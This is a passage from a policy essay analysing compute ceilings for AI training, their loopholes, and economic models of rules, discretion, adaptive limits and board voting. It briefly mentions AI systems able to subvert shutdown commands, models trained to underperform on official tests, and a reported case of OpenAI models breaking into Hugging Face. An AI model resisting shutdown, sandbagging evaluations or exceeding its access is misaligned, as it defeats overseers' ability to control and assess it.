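That would be ruinous for a free chatbot with millions of users. It might be affordable for a company that wanted a few hundred excellent answers for its own research, or for a government trying to break into a foreign network. A training ceiling therefore restricts cheap mass use more than it restricts the best performance a rich user can buy. To limit that performance too, a legislature would have to regulate how much compute customers may use on a task, which would mean regulating the ordinary use of data centers.

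Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else used. Suppose a company has a teacher model with 400 billion parameters write 2 trillion tokens of training text. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 3.6 × 10^23. Even if the law counts both, the total is about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the ceiling. The student would exceed the ceiling only if the law also counted the teacher's original training. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the outside compute distorts the relation between a model's capability and its final training run.

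A rule that counted the compute used to train the teacher model toward the ceiling would be hard to apply, because ordinary web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text. It would also come too late for large models whose weights are already public, since anyone with a copy can use them as teachers.

Distributed training splits one run between several sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. If five sites perform 4 × 10^24 operations each, the run totals 2 × 10^25, twice the ceiling, though each site is well below it. A law can cover such runs by counting all the operations that contribute to one model, whoever performs them, but enforcing it depends on inspectors finding the sites and recognizing that they are working together. The MIRI Technical Governance Team published a post in April 2026 on whether covert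 distributed runs could undermine an international limit.

### How cheaper compute brings more firms above the line

Better algorithms let developers do more below a fixed compute ceiling, and cheaper chips let more developers reach it. Suppose a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. If the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, the rate Tadepalli reports for hardware, the same run will cost about $1 million in ten years, which many start-ups could afford.

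Meanwhile, a fixed ceiling falls further behind the leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. If this continues, a ceiling set at the frontier will be a hundredth of the frontier level in less than three years.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October 2026 to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. His post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the threshold was about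 100 times below the leading models and that established companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, EconoTimes reported. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has described the draft as text for discussion with a few congressional offices, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Sacks is right that a fixed compute limit will cover more and more companies. Whether that is a defect depends on lawmakers' goal. If they want to single out the leading companies, they have to raise the limit as those companies use more compute. If they want to control a dangerous level of capability, they should expect to cover more companies as that capability becomes cheaper, because a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2036 could be much more dangerous than one trained with the same compute today.

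Defenders of compute thresholds can also point out that a threshold does not need to measure danger precisely if officials use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. If it is set too low, developers of some harmless models face unnecessary paperwork. Lawmakers can reduce that burden by exempting small firms from the heavier duties, as the state laws do with their $500 million revenue test.

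These replies work less well for a ceiling. A ceiling that is too low forbids harmless models outright, and exempting firms with low revenue would defeat the ceiling's purpose, because a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's.

### Ways to update the number

Lawmakers could leave the ceiling at 10^25 FLOP. A company planning a data center for 2036 would then know the largest training run it could lawfully carry out there, but the public would have much less certainty about what the ceiling allows, because nobody can predict what a model trained with that much compute will be able to do by then.

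A statute could instead lower the ceiling on a schedule, for example by dividing it by 3 every year. Companies would still know the ceiling for any future year, and no official could alter it under pressure. But the schedule would depend on a forecast of g. If efficiency improved by a factor of 6 a year, the ceiling would be 32 times too loose after five years. If it improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, the ceiling would be 23 times too strict.

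Supporters of a schedule would also have to agree on whether it should lower or raise the ceiling. Keeping capability constant at a g of 3 means dividing the ceiling by 3 each year, while keeping pace with the largest training runs means multiplying it by 5. Starting from 10^25, the first schedule reaches about 4 × 10^22 after five years and the second about 3 × 10^28.

A law can also let an official reset the number as evidence comes in. In the European Union, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. The AI Act mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so the Commission could justify raising or lowering the number. The secretary who would adjust the threshold every year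 under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a similar choice, but with more at stake, because the number would be a ceiling during the bill's pause.

With annual adjustments, a company could start building a data center under one limit and open it under another. A legislature could restore some predictability by capping each change at, say, a factor of 3 in either direction. After two changes, the limit would be between one-ninth and 9 times its original level. The cap would also slow the response to a breakthrough. Whether to trust an official to adjust the limit at all is a separate dispute.

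An official deciding whether to tighten the limit would also need good measurements of AI progress. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale for measuring AI capabilities could detect a sudden acceleration in simulated data. Under realistic conditions, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the simulations that contained no acceleration. A careful official would wait for other evidence before tightening the limit, and developers could train more models in the meantime.

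A capability limit avoids the changing effect of a fixed compute ceiling because it restricts what a model can do, however little compute went into it. The permanent ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes this approach. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also prohibit systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Testers could examine that ability more directly than whether a system exceeds people "across most domains".

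The main drawback of a ceiling based on capability is that a company cannot know in advance whether its model will exceed it. The company might spend $100 million on a model and then learn that it is not allowed to keep it. The ceiling would also take effect only once the forbidden model existed, unless the developer tested the model at intervals during training and stopped in time.

Test results also depend on the software around the model and on how much inference compute the testers allow. A single score can hide large differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Developers could train a model to do badly on the official tests. Most benchmarks also become too easy within months or years, so someone would have to keep choosing new ones, with much the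 same discretion as an official who resets a compute ceiling.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by using a compute threshold to decide which models officials test and a capability limit to decide which ones they forbid. A company would then know before training whether officials would test its model, but not whether the model would pass.

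## Fixed rules versus case-by-case decisions

An official who can adjust a limit as evidence comes in can also relax it under pressure, and companies will plan for that. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in connection with inflation. Their work gives reasons to bind a government to fixed rules, but it also shows when doing so does more harm than good.

### Why a well-meaning government gives way

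The standard example comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) by Kydland and Prescott, who won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this paper. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses in a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best policy is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. Builders know this, so they will not believe the government if it announces in advance that it won't protect the houses. Unless a law forbids building, they will build, and the army's engineers will then put up the levees.

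Time inconsistency occurs when a policy that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out.

A compute ceiling could fail in the same way. Imagine that companies expect the government to lift a ceiling, and build data centers that pay off only if it does. The costs to society, in made-up units, are:

- 60 if the government relaxes the ceiling after the companies have built, because of the added danger from larger models
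- 100 if it holds firm after they have built, because of idle buildings, unpaid loans and lost jobs
- 20 if the companies had believed in the ceiling and never built, because of the benefits that larger models would have brought

Once the data centers are built, a government that wants to keep costs down will relax the ceiling, because relaxing it costs society 60 and enforcing it costs 100. The companies foresee this and build, so the cost to society is 60 instead of the 20 it would have been if they hadn't built.

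Kydland and Prescott find this problem even though they assume a policymaker who shares the public's aims and considers the whole future. It arises because companies decide what to build by predicting what the government will decide later, and by the time it decides, it can no longer influence what they built. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it is that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests.

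A penalty for relaxing the ceiling can solve this problem. If the penalty is 41, the government will keep the ceiling, because relaxing it would mean a loss of 101 (60 plus 41) rather than 100. The companies then have no reason to build, so the government never incurs the penalty and society loses only 20. This can work even if the companies aren't certain that the government will keep the ceiling. A company that would gain 30 if the government relaxed the ceiling and lose 50 if it did not would build only if it put the chance of relaxation above 62.5%.

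The comparison with houses is imperfect because a data center's owner can still use it to run finished models, which a training ceiling does not restrict. If that reduced the loss from keeping the ceiling from 100 to 50, the government would keep it even without a penalty for lifting it. The example is also hypothetical, since no such ceiling is known to exist.

Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, involves the opposite temptation. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if everyone may copy it. But a government that allowed this every time would see fewer inventions, so the law fixes the length of a patent in advance. A fixed rule would similarly protect an AI developer from a regulator that promises to approve any model that passes certain tests, then adds conditions after the developer has spent $100 million.

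### When a fixed rule beats discretion

A fixed rule also has a drawback, because nobody can change it when the facts change. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) describes the trade-off for central banks. A central bank can raise employment for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. But people who understand this temptation expect higher inflation from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

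The same reasoning applies to a limit on AI. Let society's loss be:

loss = ½(a − θ)² − b(a − a_e)

Here a is how far the official relaxes the limit, and a_e is how far companies expected the official to relax it. The best relaxation given the latest news is θ, which averages zero and is negative when the news calls for a tighter limit. Its variance, σ², measures how much the news tends to move θ.

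The first term is the harm from a limit that is too loose or too tight. The second is the gain from relaxing the limit by more than companies expected, such as a burst of investment before an election. A relaxation they expected brings no such burst, because they have already built it into their plans. The parameter b is the strength of the temptation to relax the limit unexpectedly.

An official with discretion sees the news, takes the companies' expectations as given, and relaxes the limit until relaxing it slightly more would do as much harm as good. That happens when a − θ = b, so the official chooses a = θ + b. Companies anticipate this and expect an average relaxation of b. The official therefore always relaxes the limit by b too much, while the surprises average out to zero, so the average loss is b²/2.

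Under a fixed rule, a is always zero and companies expect zero, so no one can gain by surprising them. But the limit never responds to news, and the average loss is σ²/2.

The fixed rule does better only if b² exceeds σ², meaning that the temptation is larger than the typical piece of news. If b is 2, the average loss under discretion is 2. The average loss under the fixed rule is 0.5 if σ is 1 and 4.5 if σ is 3. In Barro and Gordon's own version, the uncertainty is about the strength of the temptation instead of the best policy, and comparing discretion with a rule of zero inflation gives the same test.

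Some rules are not fixed in this sense, because they set out in advance different responses to different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes them from rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period." A rule of this kind that set a equal to θ would reduce the average loss to zero, but lawmakers would have to specify today how officials should measure θ in ten years, and AI benchmarks rarely stay useful for that long.

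### What fast-moving news does to the test

The longer a fixed rule stays in place, the more new information it fails to reflect. Suppose the best level of the limit drifts unpredictably, and its variance grows by 1 each year. If b is 2, the fixed rule does better than discretion for four years and worse after that. If the variance grows by 4 each year, the rule does worse after only one year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case for a fixed ceiling is weaker in a field that changes every few months. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* similarly concludes that the best degree of commitment for central banks is higher when productivity shocks vary less.

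A statute can allow for predictable progress by lowering the ceiling on a schedule, and σ then measures only how far progress departs from the forecast. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that σ could still be large.

Fast progress can also strengthen the temptation, because companies can make more money from models just over the limit. If b and σ both double, both losses quadruple and the ranking stays the same. Nobody has measured either quantity for AI, so the test can't settle the matter.

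The formula also counts a limit that is too loose as no worse than one that is too tight, which few people worried about catastrophe would accept. Suppose excess looseness does four times as much harm. An official who takes this fully into account will set the limit too loose by only a quarter as much, and the average loss from discretion falls to b²/8. A fixed rule is too loose about half the time, so its average loss is now 1.25σ². On these figures, the fixed rule does better only if b² is more than ten times σ², though the threshold is somewhat lower if lawmakers start with a tighter limit.

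But if the official ignores the extra harm, the loss from discretion is 2b², and the fixed rule does better once b² exceeds about 0.6σ². So whether the official would take the danger of catastrophe seriously matters more than the danger itself, which is not on its own an argument for a fixed rule.

### Whether reputation could replace a law

If an official breaks a promise today, people may not believe the next one. Barro and Gordon ask whether the risk of losing trust is enough to keep a policymaker honest. In their model, people who catch the policymaker cheating distrust the policymaker for one period and then trust them again.

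If we leave the news out of the formula above, an official who has promised never to relax the limit gains b²/2 by breaking the promise, then loses b²/2 in the next period because people no longer trust the official. The official gives the next period a weight q, which is less than 1, so the gain outweighs the loss and nobody believes the promise. The strictest promise people will believe is to relax the limit by b(1 − q)/(1 + q), which is about 5% of b when q is 0.9 and 25% when q is 0.6.

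Reputation therefore works fairly well for patient officials and badly for impatient ones. Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, adds present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, and finds that it narrows the range of targets a policymaker can credibly promise.

Barro and Gordon acknowledge that the mechanism fails if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last period the policymaker has no future trust to lose, and so cheats. Everyone expects that, which removes the reason to behave in the period before, and so on back to the start. This is a serious problem for AI, because an official who expects one company to gain a decisive lead within two years, or who leaves office next January, has little reason to protect a reputation for strictness.

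### A strict regulator or an escape clause

A government can also appoint someone stricter than itself. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) shows that a society can gain from a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. But employment then varies more than it should when the economy suffers large shocks. Rogoff concludes that the ideal central banker gives inflation a "large, but finite" extra weight.

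The AI version would be a regulator who dislikes any relaxation of the limit. If the regulator puts extra weight w on leaving the limit alone, it relaxes the limit by (θ + b)/(1 + w), so an infinite w is equivalent to a fixed rule. The best value of w is b²/σ². With a b of 2 and a σ of 1, w is 4, and the regulator responds to only a fifth of the temptation (b) but also to only a fifth of the news (θ). The average loss is then 0.4, compared with 0.5 under the fixed rule and 2 under full discretion.

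*Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes giving an ordinary central banker a target that is deliberately too strict. In the formula, if an official's target is stricter than the public wants by exactly b, the amount by which the official will be tempted to exceed it, the result is the level the public wants and the loss falls to zero. But the government would have to know b and then resist changing the target.

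An escape clause keeps the limit fixed but lets the government change it in an emergency, at a political penalty. Susanne Lohmann and other economists worked on the idea around 1990. The penalty must be large enough to prevent casual use, and it should fall on the politicians rather than on society. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, allows the penalty to depend on the direction of the change. An unequal penalty suits AI because officials in the formula are tempted only to loosen the limit. An official with a b of 2 who could tighten the limit freely, but faced a political penalty of 8 for loosening it, would loosen it only when θ was above 2 and tighten it only when θ was below −2.

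The table gives the average loss when b is 2. The last row assumes that the news follows a bell curve.

| | Little news (σ = 1) | A lot of news (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rule | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Best strict regulator | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Escape clause, with a cost of 8 for loosening only | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The middle options do about as well as a fixed rule when there is little news, and much better when there is a lot. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official can change the compute threshold only in the direction companies would lobby for, which is the reverse of the escape clause in the table.

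But Obstfeld mainly warns that the same escape clause can produce a good outcome or a terrible one, depending on what people expect. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages. Higher wages cause unemployment, and a government facing unemployment is more likely to devalue. The country suffers even if no devaluation comes. He thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment stood at 12% in 1989 against a European Community average of 9.6%.

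The simple formula omits this danger, but the data-center example can show it. Suppose relaxing the ceiling brings the government a political loss of 30. If every company builds, the total loss from relaxing is 60 plus 30, which is less than the loss of 100 from holding firm, so the government relaxes the ceiling. If only one company builds, the loss from holding firm might be just 25, so the government holds firm. Each company should therefore build if it expects the others to. An escape clause that looked safe for years could fail within months once companies came to expect each other to build.

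Lohmann is more optimistic in a later article, *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, which argues that well-designed institutions can make a commitment both credible and flexible, because the audience that is watching penalizes a policymaker who defects. For AI, that audience would have to be able to tell a real emergency from an excuse.

### What central banks show

Central banks are the main test of these ideas. From about 1990 many rich countries, starting with New Zealand, gave their central banks more independence and set inflation targets. Studies that scored central banks' independence by their statutes generally found lower inflation in industrial countries with more independent banks.

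Economists disagree about how much central bank independence contributed to low inflation. A statute does not show how a bank behaves, and a government can pressure a bank that is legally independent. Voters who hate inflation may also demand an independent bank and punish politicians who let prices rise, in which case inflation would have been low anyway. Exchange rate commitments raise a similar problem. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) note in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that breaking a stronger commitment has worse consequences for policymakers, which makes them reluctant to commit strongly. A government that does so anyway may already have expected to keep its commitment. Baddeley adds that sanctions on central bankers who miss their targets have been hard to apply.

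Even the most prominent central bank falls between full commitment and pure discretion. In *How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?*, Debortoli and Lakdawala (2016) estimated a model of the American economy in which the Federal Reserve could keep to its announced plans or occasionally abandon them and start again. They found that the data fit neither extreme. Theoretical work suggests that the ability to commit matters. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues calculate that welfare is much lower when a central bank cannot commit itself than under inflation targeting.

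Commitment can therefore be a matter of degree. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, treat it as a constant chance that the policymaker will break its commitment. If a limit that should last for decades had a 10% chance of being abandoned each year, it would have only a 4% chance of surviving for 30 years. Lowering the yearly risk to 1% would raise its chance of surviving to 74%.

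Central banking is also an easier case than AI. Official statistics show within weeks whether inflation is too high, and a central bank can usually correct a mistake over the next few years. No comparable statistic measures the danger from AI, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

### An adaptive speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) claim that one kind of limit needs no commitment. They describe two ways to learn about a new technology: scaling it up to see what it does, which they call learning by doing, and keeping its scale fixed to see what emerges over time, such as slow side effects, which they call learning by waiting. Learning by doing is risky because, in their model, nobody can scale a technology back down. Learning by waiting delays the benefits.

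In the model, a single firm decides how far to scale up a technology. Society gains from a larger scale if the technology turns out to be good and loses if it turns out to be bad. The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, caps or any mix of them.

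Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good and can be used for two periods. At full scale, it brings society 10 in benefit per period if it is good and does 30 in harm per period if it is bad. Releasing it at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period, or 4 in all. If waiting one period would reveal which it is, society should wait and release the technology only if it is good, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. A firm that bears only half of the harm expects 5 per period from immediate release, or 10 in all, so it would rather release at once than wait and expect 8.

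An adaptive speed limit is a cap that the regulator resets in each period as evidence comes in. Using only public information, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself, and forbids the firm to go further. There are no taxes or subsidies below the cap. In the example, the cap is zero in the first period. In the second, it rises to full scale if the news is good and stays at zero if the news is bad.

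Learning by doing would change the cap. Suppose that waiting revealed nothing, but that a release at a tenth of full scale would show whether the technology was good or bad. The regulator should then allow a tenth in the first period. That is worth 0.2 in the first period and 7.4 in the second, when society gains 8 on average from full release of a good technology but loses 0.6 on average from a bad one that it can't withdraw. The total of 7.6 is nearly as much as waiting was worth when it revealed everything.

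Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than a speed limit, whatever the firm has learned and however much it likes to gamble. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than having the regulator run the firm directly. If the firm knows more, the speed limit does at least as well as direct control would. A firm that likes gambling more than society does will stay below the limit only if it has bad news or sees a benefit in waiting for more information, and its caution then helps society too.

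The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. Among the policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will never later find a replacement that is at least as good in every case and better in some. A regulator might, for example, pay the firm to scale up to the cap, but later it would want to stop paying, because the money encourages a firm with private bad news to keep scaling up. With the speed limit, the regulator in the example still wants to do what it announced when the second period comes.

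The results still hold in an extension where time also allows researchers to make a bad technology safe. AI companies usually give this reason for wanting more time.

Some current proposals resemble an adaptive speed limit. Amodei's delay of 60 to 90 days limits speed, but the delay is fixed. AI Futures' proposal comes closer because it would adjust minimum compute shares as measured capability rises.

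### What the theorem leaves out

The flood-plain problem does not arise in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model because the firm's only decision is how far to scale up the technology, and the cap covers that. In the terms of the earlier test, b is zero in the model, so there is no temptation and discretion does no harm. Real companies can also build data centers, sign contracts for power and take on debt, all of which make it harder for the government to hold the cap down later. For the theorem to apply, a regulator would have to limit data centers as well as training runs.

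The model also has only one firm, so nobody can cite a rival that is about to pull ahead. In the model, the regulator can observe the technology's scale directly, but neither training compute nor test scores measure the scale of AI well.

The theorem's biggest gap is that it does not cover a regulator whom the industry has captured. The regulator is assumed to share society's aims throughout, and time consistency means only that this same regulator won't want to change course. In the two-period example, a regulator who came to value the technology as the firm does would allow full release at once, since 10 is more than 8, and society would get 4 instead of 8.

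It also doesn't cover a successor with different aims, who might be stricter or more lenient. Suppose the waiting period left a 5% chance that the technology was bad. Society should then release it, for an expected gain of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30, or 8. A new regulator who counted the harm as ten times larger would expect a loss of 5.5 and keep the ban. In both cases the regulator would, by its own standards, be following an adaptive limit faithfully.

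Koh and Sanguanmoo are therefore right that the limit works "without commitment" in the problem they study, but this does not make a limit durable. A country that adopted an adaptive speed limit would still need a legal way to protect the regulator's aims from the next government. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limit and how to monitor and enforce it.

An adaptive limit may even make capture harder to notice. Everyone can see when an official breaks a fixed ceiling, but an official who raises an adaptive one will cite new evidence, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it justified the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo's own reading of the evidence shows how much people can disagree. In June 2026 they called the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, partly because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm." The next month OpenAI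 disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. One regulator might treat the break-in as a reason to lower the cap, and another as an ordinary security failure that the company could fix.

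## How people who disagree about AI could agree on a rule

A regulator who expects AI to go well and one who fears a catastrophe will read the same evidence differently, so it matters how many people must approve a change to a limit. Constitutional economics is the study of how people choose the rules for making later decisions. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out its central argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which is that people who would never agree on a particular decision may still agree on a procedure for making it.

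### Choosing a rule and choosing under it

Buchanan developed the distinction with Geoffrey Brennan in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). In their example, a dairy farmer opposes a cut in the government's support for milk prices because it would almost certainly make him poorer. The same farmer might favor a rule against government interference with any price. He would lose the milk price support but also pay less for other goods, and he can't easily tell whether he would be better off overall.

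In AI, people make a choice under existing rules when they decide whether a certain company may start a training run next month, and they choose a rule when they decide how many board members must approve a higher compute ceiling.

Brennan and Buchanan call the farmer's position a veil of uncertainty. People behind it cannot predict whether they will win or lose from later decisions, so self-interest leads them to a rule they could tolerate either way. An article on Econlib gives Buchanan's standard example, liability for accidents. Hardly anyone knows whether they will cause the next accident or be its victim, so nearly everyone could accept the same liability rule. The philosopher John Rawls had asked people to imagine that they did not know their place in society. Buchanan's veil relies on actual uncertainty instead, so it works only to the extent that people are uncertain.

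People are less certain how a rule will affect them when it covers many cases and will last. A balanced-budget rule for a single year would just be a budget decision. Uncertainty also makes people wary of disaster. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a lottery whose winner decides who goes to prison and for how long. All citizens have the same chance of winning, but almost all would reject the lottery because they have far more to lose if someone else wins than to gain if they do.

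Brennan and Buchanan also assume that officials pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do. This is harsher than the assumption behind time inconsistency, which can cause even an official who shares the public's aims to fail. They defend their assumption by noting that a customer may trust a builder but still have a lawyer write the contract as if the builder were a cheat, because the contract is meant for that situation.

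Brennan and Buchanan add that unusually bad officials do more harm than unusually good ones do good. Suppose the harm is the square of how far an official relaxes a limit. Three officials who relax it by 0, 1 and 2 units do harm of 0, 1 and 4, or about 1.7 on average. Lawmakers who planned for the average official would expect harm of only 1. They accept that strict rules will sometimes stop a well-meaning official from doing something useful.

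### How many people should have to agree

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock weigh two costs that a person expects from a voting rule. The cost of being overruled is the harm from decisions others make against their wishes. It falls as more people have to agree, reaching zero under unanimity, when everyone has a veto. The cost of deciding is the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the loss from worthwhile deals that never happen. It rises as more people have to agree, and steeply near unanimity, because each voter can then demand a lot in return for consenting. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they call the cost of deciding the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity.

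Let q be the share of voters who must agree, and suppose that:

total cost = 100(1 − q)² + 40q²

The first term is the harm from being overruled and the second is the burden of deciding. The numbers are invented. As q rises, the harm falls at a rate of 200(1 − q) and the burden grows at a rate of 80q. The total is lowest where these rates are equal, at q = 200/280, or about 0.71. If being overruled does twice as much harm, the condition becomes 400(1 − q) = 80q, and the best q is about 0.83.

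Now imagine a seven-member board that must vote before anyone may train above an existing compute ceiling.

| Votes needed to raise the ceiling | Cost of being overruled | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if being overruled costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.4 | 13.1 | 31.4 | 49.8 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 36.7 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

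Five votes are best at the original costs, and six if being overruled is twice as harmful.

A simple majority has no special status in this model, and Buchanan and Tullock see little reason to prefer 51% to 49%. They would use different majorities for different decisions, with near-unanimity where a decision could take away people's property or rights. They also expect people to accept a smaller majority if laws have to be general, because general laws make it harder to single anyone out. If a ban on rules aimed at particular companies reduced the cost of being overruled from 100 to 60, the best q would fall to 0.6, and four votes would be enough on this board.

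People can also compare the board with having no board. Someone who expects a loss of 34, in the same units, from an AI industry without limits should support the board only if the required share is between about 52% and 91%. Below that range, they should expect more harm from the board's decisions than from the companies, and above it, the losses from haggling outweigh the board's benefits.

The main difficulty is that people stand to lose in different ways. A company that wants to train a larger model loses mainly from delay and deadlock, while a resident who fears that model loses mainly from being overruled, and so would want the rule to require a larger majority than the company would.

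### Permission or prohibition as the default

Requiring a high majority protects whatever rule the law starts with. Suppose a decision takes five votes, and the board splits four to three in favor of allowing a larger training run. If the law forbids such runs until the board approves them, the run is illegal, because only four members support it. If the law allows them until the board forbids them, the same run is legal, because only three members oppose it.

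Buchanan and Tullock's work can support either default. An AI company could cite their view that restrictions on property rights should require near-unanimous agreement. But their practical example is zoning, where a town lists the permitted uses of a piece of land and may require near-consensus among the neighbors before it changes them. Residents could cite that example to demand a veto over larger models. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) argues that Buchanan starts from prohibition, since he allows an act only if everyone agrees to it or declines to veto it.

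The philosopher Brian Barry used the same ambiguity to criticize the whole approach in *Political Argument* (1965). He imagined five passengers in a railway carriage with no sign saying whether smoking is allowed. If smoking is allowed at the start, one smoker can veto a ban and the others have to breathe the smoke, while if it is forbidden, one non-smoker can veto any change. So giving everyone a veto does not protect everyone from outcomes they don't want. The political scientist Douglas Rae took up this criticism in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, which traces the ideal of consent from John Locke to Buchanan and Tullock.

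In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock also count the harm from failing to act together. But their first curve falls to zero at unanimity, which can make it seem that a veto makes everyone safe.

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many people should have to agree before a policy is imposed. If getting a policy you oppose is as bad as losing one you support, the answer is a simple majority. Taylor (1969) confirmed this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Suppose each of the seven board members is equally likely to favor or oppose an increase in the ceiling, whatever the others think. A member would then be on the losing side 34% of the time if an increase requires four votes, 38% if it requires five, 45% if it requires six and 49% if it requires all seven.

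A mistaken increase in a compute ceiling could be much worse than a mistaken refusal, because it may be impossible to undo, so the two errors may not deserve the equal weights that make sense for many other decisions. Suppose a member thinks a wrong increase does k times as much harm as a wrong refusal. On the same assumptions, that member should want an increase to require five votes if k is between about 1.3 and 2.5, six if it is between 2.5 and 6, and unanimity above that.

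This is the case for requiring more votes to loosen a limit than to tighten it. If k is 2, loosening should take five votes. Tightening should take only three, because the harms are reversed.

For example, seven members might prefer ceilings of 1, 2, 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100, in units of 10^25 FLOP. Each supports any small step toward their preferred ceiling.

| Votes to raise | Votes to lower | Where the ceiling settles |
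|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | At 10 |
| 5 | 5 | Anywhere from 4 to 20, depending on where it starts |
| 5 | 4 | Anywhere from 4 to 10, depending on where it starts |
| 5 | 3 | At 4 |

If five votes can raise the ceiling and three can lower it, the starting point no longer matters, which answers Barry's objection. The board would still be biased toward caution, but the lawmakers would have chosen that bias openly.

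Three members could keep lowering the ceiling until it shut down most of the industry. A statute could reduce this danger by letting three members lower the ceiling for six months and requiring four to keep it there longer.

Supporters of faster development could also reject the assumption that k is above 1. If larger models would bring major medical advances or keep an authoritarian rival from taking the lead, a wrong refusal could do more harm than a wrong increase, and loosening should then need fewer votes than tightening. The two sides would still disagree about k, but that disagreement may be easier to settle, because people can compromise on a number of votes without agreeing about the future of AI.

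### How thin the veil is for AI companies

Buchanan and Tullock list what has to be true before someone will support a rule that serves a private interest. The person must be able to:

- predict which issues will come up
- predict how a generally efficient rule would settle some of them
- see that some of those outcomes would be bad for them
- find another rule that would give them better outcomes on those issues
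- gain more from that rule than it costs them on everything else
- get everyone else to agree to it

Buchanan and Tullock think the first four are often true, and rely on the last two to keep self-serving rules out.

Today's leading AI companies plausibly meet all but the last of these conditions. They know their own revenue and the size of the training runs they are planning. The FRONTIER Act names no company, but its revenue and spending tests are so high that any lobbyist could list the companies that meet them. The need for general agreement protects the public very little here, because Congress can pass a statute without the consent of everyone it affects. David Sacks complained that Anthropic's draft bill would favor established companies, which is the kind of advantage that a thicker veil would hide.

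Buchanan and Tullock say their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting coalitions, one of which is clearly stronger. They think some movement between the groups is enough for the analysis to apply. Whether it applies to AI therefore depends partly on whether the companies now in the lead expect to stay there.

Delaying a rule's start date would make companies less sure whether they would gain from it. Suppose a rule benefits whichever company is ahead when it takes effect by 10 and harms each of the others by 15. A company that is 90% sure of leading expects to gain 7.5, so it supports the rule. If the rule starts in ten years and the company puts its chance of leading then at 40%, it expects to lose 5 and should oppose the rule.

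Brennan and Buchanan recommend such delays. They contrast a tax on future income, which people can plan for, with a tax on wealth that people built up under earlier rules. A ceiling on future training runs is like the income tax, and an order to delete lawfully trained models is like the wealth tax.

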